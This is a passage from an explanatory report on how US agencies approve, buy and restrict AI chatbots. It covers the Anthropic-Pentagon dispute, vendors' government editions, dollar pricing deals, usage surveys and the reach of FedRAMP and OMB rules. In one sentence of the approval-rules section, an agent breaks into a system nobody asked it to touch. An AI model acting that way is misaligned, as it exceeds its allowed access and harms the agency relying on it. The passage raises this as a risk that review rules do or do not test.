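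The same court had rejected Kaspersky's challenge in 2018, but in that case Congress itself had ordered the ban.

### Where the dispute stands

Lin's August judgment did not end the Pentagon's ban. In early September, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was legally correct because the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 was still in force.

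On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

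Going into December 2026, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon's exclusion remains in effect. Defense contractors may not use Claude for the Pentagon work that the exclusion covers, though they may use it for unrelated customers. None of the measures applied to Congress, and House staff could still use Claude.

The label may lead contractors to avoid Anthropic's products even where the law allows their use. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using the products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for private customers has to be able to prove it, and some may find it easier to switch to another model.

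## How did vendors respond?

Kaspersky, Huawei and Anthropic challenged their bans in court, but most vendors tried to sell governments something they would accept. They built separate versions of their products, sold them through companies that already had approval, cut prices or agreed to new contract terms. Kaspersky also moved customers' data to Switzerland.

### Separate versions for government

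Microsoft runs three clouds for American public bodies and their contractors. The basic one, GCC, keeps data in the United States. GCC High and the Defense Department's cloud are more isolated from Microsoft's commercial systems. Microsoft distinguishes "data residency" (where data is stored) from "data sovereignty" (which laws and staff control access to it).

Microsoft released its AI assistant, Copilot, to its government clouds one at a time. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* (Jones, 2025), screened American staff manage the data centers for GCC High, one of these clouds, and web search is off by default to keep sensitive text from leaving the protected system. Prompts and answers stay in the government cloud. At launch, this version lacked GPT-5, image generation and a tool for running code, which Microsoft planned to add in the first half of 2026.

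When the House blocked commercial Copilot in March 2024, Microsoft had already announced a roadmap for government versions and intended to deliver them later that year, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot*. The block therefore did not prompt Microsoft to build them. The company was probably responding to the security requirements that apply across the federal government.

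OpenAI's first government edition, ChatGPT Gov, let agencies host the software in their own accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and manage security and privacy themselves. According to GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov*, Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's government sales, said customers could authorize it faster because they would be "inheriting the control" they already had in place. He thought some could have it running within a month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), the product had many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise and the same usage policies as OpenAI's other services. Its model, GPT-4o, was eight months old but still the company's flagship.

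OpenAI hosts the later FedRAMP version of ChatGPT Enterprise itself. Each agency's policy determines how long conversations are kept, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. The web version supports only ordinary chat, and "Work mode" is planned but not yet available. In October 2026 OpenAI stopped many business customers from creating new custom GPTs (chatbots set up for a particular task) but exempted FedRAMP workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

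Claude Gov, one of Anthropic's two similarly named government editions, is a separate set of models for classified work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less" when handling classified material and better understand intelligence documents and languages important to national security. The company said they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Claude Gov therefore behaves differently from Anthropic's commercial product, while Copilot and ChatGPT Gov mainly run ordinary models in a different hosting environment.

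The Claude for Government application runs Anthropic's commercial models in a FedRAMP High environment for unclassified work. In July 2026 Anthropic added its agentic tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in a desktop version built on the same application that businesses use. Conversation history stays on the agency's device, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). There is no web or mobile version.

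Google's Gemini for Government is a bundle of AI tools and cloud services, including products authorized at FedRAMP High. It differs from Google's commercial offer mainly in its hosting and terms. In October 2026, Google previewed an agentic product designed specifically for government services.

Agencies often waited more than a year for products that businesses already had:

| Product | Commercial release | Government release | Delay |
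|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | GCC, December 2024 | 13 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | Defense Department cloud, August 2025 | 21 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | GCC High, December 2025 | 25 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | ChatGPT Gov, January 2025 | 17 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | FedRAMP version, April 2026 | 32 months |
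| Claude Code | May 2025 | Claude for Government beta, July 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 in Copilot | August 2025 | All three government clouds, by April 2026 | Up to 8 months |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Claude for Government beta, July 2026 | 6 months |

Some agencies could get these tools sooner in other ways. For example, they could run Claude Code through Amazon's or Google's authorized clouds before Anthropic added it to its own government product.

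New models now tend to reach government customers faster than new products do. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came to Claude for Government in September 2026, about a week after Amazon added the model to its government cloud, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Microsoft's government customers were further behind. *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026) announced in April that Copilot chats for government customers now ran on GPT-5.1. Commercial customers got GPT-5.5 Instant the following month.

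### Selling through a company that already has approval

FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, not AI models on their own. Anthropic tells public sector customers that its models are "software components" that run inside an authorized environment. A developer can therefore supply agencies without its own authorization if another company hosts its model in an authorized service.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic began selling to defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the data analysis company Palantir. By October 2026, agencies could use Claude at FedRAMP High through Amazon or Google. Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic hosts itself, was still going through FedRAMP 20x, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026).

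Suppose a company with 30 employees has built a translation model. On the traditional FedRAMP route, it would need a sponsor and a costly assessment of its own. If Amazon offers the model inside its government cloud, assessors have already examined the data centers, encryption and login system. An agency still has to authorize its own use, but much of the evidence it needs already exists.

This works only if the model runs inside the authorized service. Amazon's online marketplace also sells Claude Enterprise, but an agency that buys it there does not get a FedRAMP-authorized product.

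The host gains too, since every model it adds gives agencies another reason to stay on its cloud. In July 2026 Microsoft began letting agencies in GCC turn on Claude inside Copilot. Users with a premium Copilot license pay nothing extra for Claude, but it is not available in the basic chat, according to *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud (GCC)* (2026), so agencies that want Claude in their office software have a reason to buy more from Microsoft. Anthropic gets users it might not have reached, but Microsoft controls the menu where Claude appears next to OpenAI's models.

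OpenAI similarly depended on Microsoft, because ChatGPT Gov ran only on Azure. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built government products they can sell directly. When Anthropic announced its desktop version, it pointed out that agencies would not need a separate relationship with a cloud provider.

### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 GSA announced a series of deals under OneGov, its program for negotiating software prices for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Anthropic matched that price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts, and Google charged 47 cents. At its normal price of $60 per user per month, Claude for Government would have cost an agency with 10,000 users $7.2 million a year.

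The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Anthropic and Google first agreed to short extensions. By late November, GSA's *Buy SI* (the agency now calls AI "super intelligence") listed these terms:

| Vendor | Promotional price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50 percent off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 percent off usage until January 2029 |
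| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until the end of February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, so an agency's bill depends on how much its staff use the models. Neither requires a minimum purchase, and both extended the discount to state and local governments. But usage is hard to predict, especially with AI agents, which may read thousands of pages to finish one task. The research firm Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost (cited in Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA advises agencies to set limits and check their usage regularly. Its own testing platform, USAi, now charges a platform fee plus usage costs.

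Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, had predicted that the cheap deals would weaken the government's position. In a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She was more concerned about habit than about technical barriers to switching, because staff who have spent a year building projects in one chatbot will resist starting again in another, and the vendor knows this.

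GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its renewal plans that August. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued at a webinar with Tillipman that the government loses leverage when each agency negotiates alone. When GSA announced OpenAI's new deal in September, Stanton said agencies had wanted to try the tools before committing to a long-term purchase. She called paying for use "the next logical step" and said other AI companies were welcome to compete.

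Central negotiation probably helped. OpenAI and Anthropic had to offer large discounts even after agencies had come to rely on their products, and agencies can still choose among several vendors. But Stanton's argument does not address staff's habit of using particular tools, and the new discounts only postpone the problem. When the discounts end, some staff will have used the same tools for more than three years.

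GSA says its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If the savings figure compares the promotional prices with list prices, it is too high, because many agencies would have bought fewer licenses at list price, or none.

### Why moving to Switzerland did not help Kaspersky

Kaspersky tried to show that customers could trust it despite its Russian headquarters. In October 2017, a month after the US directive against its products, it promised to let outsiders review its source code. In 2018 it began moving the processing of European customers' threat data, including suspicious files found by its antivirus program, to Zurich. By late 2020 it had done the same for customers in the United States, Canada and several other countries.

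Kaspersky opened "transparency centers", where governments and business customers could read the source code and inspect updates. They could also compile the code to check that it matched the program the company distributed.

These measures addressed some real concerns. Customers could check for an obvious backdoor, and data was harder for Russian officials to seize in Zurich than in Moscow. But neither changed who controlled the company, which was US officials' main worry, and many of its developers still worked in Russia. An antivirus program also receives new instructions many times a day, so a clean review gives little assurance about later updates, including one sent to a single customer.

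Germany's cybersecurity agency reached a similar conclusion in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software, warning that Russia could force the company to carry out an attack. US regulators rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards in 2024. To satisfy them, the company would probably have had to give up control of its American business, a much bigger change than moving servers.

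### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted from the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that the Pentagon had demanded and Anthropic had refused, then published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

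OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic wanted a limit that applied whatever the law said. OpenAI's limit depends partly on rules that the Pentagon writes for itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the current rules even if they change later. But the published text gives a dated version for only one of the rules it cites, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

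Three days later, on March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that tightened the surveillance terms. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system to spy on Americans in the United States, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies, which Anthropic feared existing law would allow. The word "intentionally" may leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

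OpenAI argues that its technical controls make these promises easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI also operates its own filters and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. Anthropic could not see what users typed into Claude Gov. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, the company has a better chance of noticing a violation, but outsiders cannot check whether it does because the work is classified.

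Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports. The contract is classified, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that under its terms, the Pentagon should not use the AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control", and Google has no veto over how the government uses it. In Google's public statement, a spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "private and public consensus" against such uses without human oversight.

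Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed in its Pentagon deal to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 560 Google employees had urged the company to refuse it. In February, however, Google had withdrawn from another military project, a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

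Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI accepted similar terms. xAI does not appear to have published its contract wording, so it is hard to tell whether it obtained any limits of its own.

### Which demands changed products for everyone?

Kaspersky made the broadest changes, moving data for ordinary customers throughout whole regions. It had more reason to do so than the AI companies because it was losing business well beyond government over doubts about its loyalty. A separate edition for US agencies would not have reassured private customers in other countries, such as banks and families.

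Vendors mostly met government security requirements by making separate versions of their products for agencies. Microsoft, for example, did not turn off web search for all Copilot users or limit its commercial data centers to screened American staff. Isolating systems in this way is expensive and delays new features, and most businesses do not need it. Vendors' business versions already included other controls that agencies wanted, such as central account management and limits on training with customer data.

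The gap between government and commercial versions is narrowing. Claude for Government now uses the same desktop application as the commercial product, and FedRAMP 20x approved a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that OpenAI hosts itself. Vendors may also have made security improvements for government and extended them to all customers without announcing it, but there is no documented example among these cases.

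The Pentagon's demands changed only what the military could do with AI tools. OpenAI and Google negotiated terms for their defense contracts, and Anthropic trained Claude Gov for a small group of classified users. Ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude kept the same models and usage policies. Commercial practice, however, influenced government pricing. Businesses had already begun paying by the token when OpenAI and Anthropic moved federal agencies to the same system.

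## Did the rules change how much public employees use AI?

American public employees were more than twice as likely to use AI at work in late 2025 as in mid-2023. Agencies loosened their rules in those years, but chatbots also got much better, and vendors cut prices to a dollar or less per agency. Use would probably have risen even if the rules had stayed the same, so the rise alone does not show that authorization caused it.

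A convincing test would compare similar employees who got the same tool at different times. If one benefits office gave its staff a chatbot in January and another did so in July, researchers could compare the two offices in the spring. They would also have to count AI use on employees' own phones, or a switch from unapproved to approved use would look like new use. No US agency appears to have published such a comparison. The agencies that dropped Claude in early 2026 could have tested the effect of removing a tool, but only if they had recorded how much staff used Claude and what they used afterwards.

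It is also getting harder to ask all federal employees the same question. In November 2026, the Office of Personnel Management ended its government-wide employee survey and left each agency to run its own, according to *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (Wagner, 2026).

### What agencies reported

The longest official record is the annual inventory in which agencies list their "use cases", or particular applications of AI, such as a tool that translates immigration documents. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) identified the entries that used generative AI in the inventories of 11 agencies.

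| Inventory | All AI, government-wide | All AI, GAO's 11 agencies | Generative AI, same 11 agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700 | 571 | 32 |
| 2024 | 1,757 or 2,133 | 1,110 | 282 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | No count | No count |

Generative AI entries rose almost ninefold between 2023 and 2024, when several agencies were still blocking public chatbots. The blocks evidently did not stop agencies from starting their own projects. But 159 of the 282 entries were tools that agencies were still planning, buying or building, so the count is a better measure of official interest than of daily use.

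The two government-wide totals for 2024 produce different growth rates. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used 1,757 and reported a 105 percent increase. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported a 69 percent increase, which is consistent with the higher total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The lower total is probably an early count that missed late submissions. More agencies also took part over time, with Brookings counting 21 in the 2023 inventory and 41 in the 2025 inventory.

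The counting rules also changed in 2024, when new guidance clarified what counted as research and development. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that their totals fell as a result. NASA then reported 425 use cases for 2025, the second-highest figure in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Much of that swing probably reflects changes in how use cases were counted rather than in how much NASA used AI.

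In 2025 OMB added a separate category for widely used tools. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* now has a second list with estimated license counts, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* has a second list for 2025 but not for 2024. The total of 3,611 covers "individual" use cases, so it probably leaves out the second lists, where an ordinary office chatbot would be most likely to appear. If so, the total could include a small prototype but omit a chatbot with 50,000 users.

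The Pentagon does not have to report to the public inventory, so the more than one million people who have used GenAI.mil do not appear in it. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventories are reasonable evidence that agencies started many more AI projects, but they do not measure how many employees use AI or how often.

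### What employees reported

Surveys come closer to answering that question. The polling company Gallup asks a random sample of American workers how often they use AI in their jobs. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that 17 percent of public employees used it at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2023, 28 percent a year later and 43 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that the share who used it several times a week or more rose from 10 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in late 2025.

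Growth in use did not visibly speed up after agencies lifted the federal blocks of 2023, as it should have if the blocks had held back a lot of use. Use rose by 11 percentage points in the first year and by 15 points over the next 18 months, or about 10 points a year. Use in the whole American workforce rose at a similar pace, from 21 percent in 2023 to nearly half in fall 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported that Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 workers that fall.

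This is weak evidence against a large effect, because most American public employees work for states, cities and school districts, which do not have to follow federal blocks or FedRAMP. A big change inside federal agencies could barely change the average for all public employees.

The gap between the public and private sectors was small. In late 2025, 41 percent of private employees used AI at least a few times a year, a slightly smaller share than in government, but 25 percent used it several times a week, compared with 21 percent of public employees. (Both sectors' totals are somewhat below the "nearly half" reported for all workers that fall, so they are best compared with each other.) A larger share of government employees work at desks, where AI is most useful. Frequent use was 40 percent in finance, for example, and 19 percent in retail. If Gallup compared only office workers, the public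 sector would probably be further behind.

Use has kept rising since. By August 2026, 53 percent of US employees in the public and private sectors combined used AI at least a few times a year, 32 percent several times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users now spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

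Other surveys of public employees found less use, partly because they asked different people about a narrower technology:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | More than 1,000 civil servants in 12 US states | One in four used generative AI for work; one in six used it weekly |
| InnovateUS, 2026 | More than 106,000 public employees about to start an AI course | 51 percent had never used generative AI |
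| New York State training pilot | Employees of several state agencies | 41 percent had never used generative AI; 87 percent had no earlier training |

The Hoover Institution survey is the closest of the three to a general picture of state employees. InnovateUS, which trains public employees, surveyed people who had signed up for a course (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). New York's figures, reported by Government Technology, also come from people in training. Beginners have more reason to take a course, so both groups may include a larger share of beginners than the public workforce does.

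### How much use is unapproved?

In the InnovateUS survey, 19 percent of respondents who had never used generative AI, or about a tenth of all respondents, were not sure whether they were allowed to use it. The obstacle for these employees may be an unclear rule, which an agency could clarify with a one-page notice.

Employees who ignore a rule are harder to count, because they have good reason not to admit it. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers said they had secretly used banned AI tools, and some had entered confidential data. The figure is not specific to government, and surveys of this kind often come from software companies with a commercial interest in the results. The evidence for public employees is mostly anecdotal, such as the case of the House aide who built a database in a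 personal Claude account.

An agency that blocks a chatbot on its network will see the traffic stop, even if half the staff keep using the chatbot on their phones. If the agency later approves a similar tool, its records will show a sudden jump in use, although some of those employees had been using AI all along. Gallup avoids part of this problem because it does not ask whether the employer allowed the tool, but for the same reason its data cannot show how much of the use was against the rules.

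### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The closest thing to an experiment was Italy's nationwide ban on ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, the country's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It reopened the service on April 28 after changing its privacy notices and age checks. Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could compare Italians with similar people in neighboring countries.

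Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in other European countries over the same days, to account for anything that affected programmers everywhere. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

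Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined whether people got around the ban. They used daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to compare Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban. The use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly in Italy. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban, and that finding them took up working time.

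A 50 percent drop is hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and many of the programmers in the sample had probably never used it for work. Two days of data can also be very noisy. A second paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users and compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain in the week before the ban and the week after it. It found no general collapse in output. Less experienced users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users got less done on routine tasks.

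Other researchers got a third answer in *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers about 88,000 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal and uses both the start and end of the ban. Access to ChatGPT raised productivity by an estimated 6.4 percent. The average Italian developer in the data made about six contributions a week, so the gain was less than half a contribution a week. Novices gained the most, which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 result. The difference may come from the longer period, the countries chosen for comparison or the way each team measured output.

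Together, the studies make a modest loss of output more believable than a large one. The finding on workarounds is probably more useful to a government, but it doesn't apply directly to a workplace rule. The Italian order bound OpenAI, so a programmer who connected through another country was not disobeying an employer, whereas a civil servant who does the same on an agency laptop may face discipline. But the civil servant also has an easier way around the block, since ChatGPT still works on a private phone. Workplace blocks also last much longer than four weeks, which gives an agency time to offer a replacement. All three papers measure code, so they are weak evidence about caseworkers who mostly write letters.

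### What happened when governments handed out Copilot

Britain and Australia gave thousands of officials an approved tool. These employees had permission and a paid license, so any remaining limits on their use must have had other causes.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency coordinated a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot from January to June 2024, with more than 7,600 staff at over 60 agencies. Only about a third of participants used Copilot daily. Participants estimated that it saved them up to about an hour a day on tasks such as summarizing documents and writing first drafts.

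In Britain, 20,000 officials at 12 organizations used Copilot from the end of September to the end of December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A State Department official gave nearly the same estimate for StateChat, the department's own chatbot (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The reported time savings are participants' guesses about how long a task would otherwise have taken. Neither national trial compared Copilot users with a randomly chosen group without it. Many participants were keen to take part, and those who hoped to keep their license had a reason to overstate the savings. Users may also remember how quickly Copilot produced a draft and forget how long they spent correcting it.

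The British Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot more carefully. It gave out 1,000 licenses between October and December 2024, mostly to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and its evaluators watched some employees do set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on the emails. They made slides faster but less well, and analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Usage logs recorded little more than one Copilot action per person per working day.

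Approval gave employees access to Copilot but did not lead them to use it regularly. Copilot has improved a great deal since 2024, so a similar trial today might find that employees use it more and do better work with it.

### Other reasons for slow adoption

Officials at the 12 agencies in GAO's review named several obstacles to using generative AI:

| Obstacle | Agencies that reported it |
|---|---|
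| Existing federal policy, such as privacy and cybersecurity rules | 10 |
| Getting enough computing power and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training people with AI skills | 6 |
| Keeping use policies up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Data security rules that may prevent research in some areas | 5 |
| Waiting for FedRAMP authorizations | 3 |

Rules are at the top of GAO's list of problems, but they are mostly older rules on privacy, security and purchasing. Only GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs mentioned delays from FedRAMP. GAO's figures count the agencies that had each problem and don't measure how serious it was. One missing authorization can block a chatbot across an entire department, while a shortage of computing power may affect only one laboratory. GAO published the list in July 2025, before FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots.

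Brookings suspects that the job cuts of early 2025 also removed some of the people who could introduce AI. The government had planned to hire hundreds of AI specialists in 2024 and 2025, and new employees are easier to dismiss because they are on probation. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Brookings also suggests that staff may be reluctant to adopt a tool that the administration has openly linked to job cuts.

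Staff cuts may slow the careful introduction of AI while also giving managers more reason to rely on it. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a person in charge of AI tasks was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reported. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring.

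Training and management seem to matter a good deal. Makridis found that in public organizations that had adopted AI, 65 percent of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37 percent of those with little support. That difference is seven times as large as the gap between the public and private sectors. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers across the economy, reports a similar pattern for training. Among AI users whose employers had formally trained them, 83 percent said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of users without training. Neither result proves that support or training caused the difference, since managers may encourage AI most where it is already useful.

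Old computer systems and badly organized data limit what an approved chatbot can do. If an office keeps its case files as scanned pages in a 20-year-old database, a chatbot cannot search them until someone converts them. Budgeting also causes delays, because agencies start planning their spending about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. An official would have had to predict in early 2025, for example, what AI the agency would need in late 2026.

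Reported AI use also varies with agency size. Large agencies reported an average of 211 use cases each in 2025, while Brookings found an average of five at small agencies, which have fewer than 1,000 employees. Both buy from the same FedRAMP list and follow the same OMB memoranda. Large agencies have more varied work, which gives them more possible uses for AI, and they can also pay people to try new tools, negotiate contracts and fill in the inventory.

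## Do approval rules test whether an AI model is safe?

An agency that approves an AI tool accepts its risks, but the review behind the approval may cover only some of them. Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to summarize applicants' medical files. The official who decides could ask three questions:

- Is the data protected? The vendor's staff or a hacker might read the files.
- Is the model reliable for this use? It might leave out a diagnosis, and the agency might then refuse a benefit to someone who qualifies.
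- Could the model do serious harm? It might help a user plan a cyberattack or, if it can act by itself, break into a system that nobody asked it to touch.

A well-encrypted service can run a model that invents diagnoses, and an accurate model can run on a server that anyone can break into. US rules cover the three questions unevenly:

| Rule | Is the data protected? | Is the model reliable for this use? | Could the model do serious harm? |
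|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on products and suppliers | Often the main concern | No test | Suspicion of sabotage or spying |
| Authority to operate and FedRAMP | Detailed review | No test | Access controls limit the damage |
| M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI | Privacy effects of high-impact uses | Agency must test high-impact uses | Only harm from the particular use |
| M-26-04, on "unbiased AI" | Not covered | Truthfulness and neutrality only | Not covered |
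| GSA's AI contract clause | Detailed requirements | Government may test | Government may test |
| CAISI's testing of new models | Not its purpose | Not its main purpose | Tests, if the developer agrees |
| House and Senate rules | Main concern | House staff must settle the text of bills themselves | Senate has not authorized agents |

### What FedRAMP examines

FedRAMP evaluates cloud services "against a common baseline of security controls", according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*. The controls cover areas such as logins, encryption and monitoring. They can limit the damage a model does, since an agent cannot delete files it has no permission to open. But an assessor could confirm most of them without prompting the model.

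FedRAMP's first plan for moving generative AI up the queue included predefined benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores. After feedback from customers, it replaced them with model cards, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). In a model card, the developer describes how it trained and tested a model and what risks it found. The five criteria that FedRAMP adopted for chatbots in August 2025 mention neither benchmarks nor model cards, and an inaccurate chatbot could meet all of them if enough agencies wanted it.

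The changes of 2026 did not close this gap. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* explains that the required controls stayed the same when FedRAMP renamed its approval a "certification". The automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x gives officials more current information about a service's security settings, but not about the quality of the model's answers. Vought told agencies in 2025 to update their authorization procedures for AI where necessary, so an agency can add tests of the model but must design them itself.

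### Tests for high-impact uses

The main rules on reliability are in M-25-21, the White House memorandum that requires safeguards for high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test how such AI is likely to perform in real use. Agencies rarely have access to a commercial model's code or training data. Without that access, they must test the model another way, such as by sending it questions and studying its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

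The benefits agency could have the chatbot summarize 300 closed cases, then count how many summaries left out something that mattered to the decision. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the required impact assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. The agency must also train the staff who operate the tool and, where appropriate, offer applicants a human review and appeal.

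These rules test a model only in the use an agency plans for it. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, moving robots that could injure people, and handling hazardous chemicals or biological agents, but an official can document why a particular use does not qualify. An agent that books travel would probably fall outside the rules, even if it could also send a confidential attachment to the wrong person.

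Vought's list of possible sources of AI risk includes outputs that help people do harm deliberately. But none of the seven required practices specifically tests for such outputs. The practices also do not apply to intelligence agencies.

### The memorandum on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, explains how agencies must apply the order when they buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. The models must meet two principles. The first requires them to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, political neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers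 unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

When an agency invites offers for an LLM, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides and other resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if needed, such as the results of the vendor's bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, or a list of training work done outside the United States. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The contract should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

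Model cards may give buyers some safety evidence, since they often describe a model's risks and the developer's safeguards. Agencies may also use these disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. But any extra requests should focus on truthfulness and neutrality. A model could satisfy both principles and still give a user accurate instructions for a cyberattack.

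The evidence also comes mostly from the vendor. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend them. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, and does not apply to national security systems.

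### GSA's contract clause

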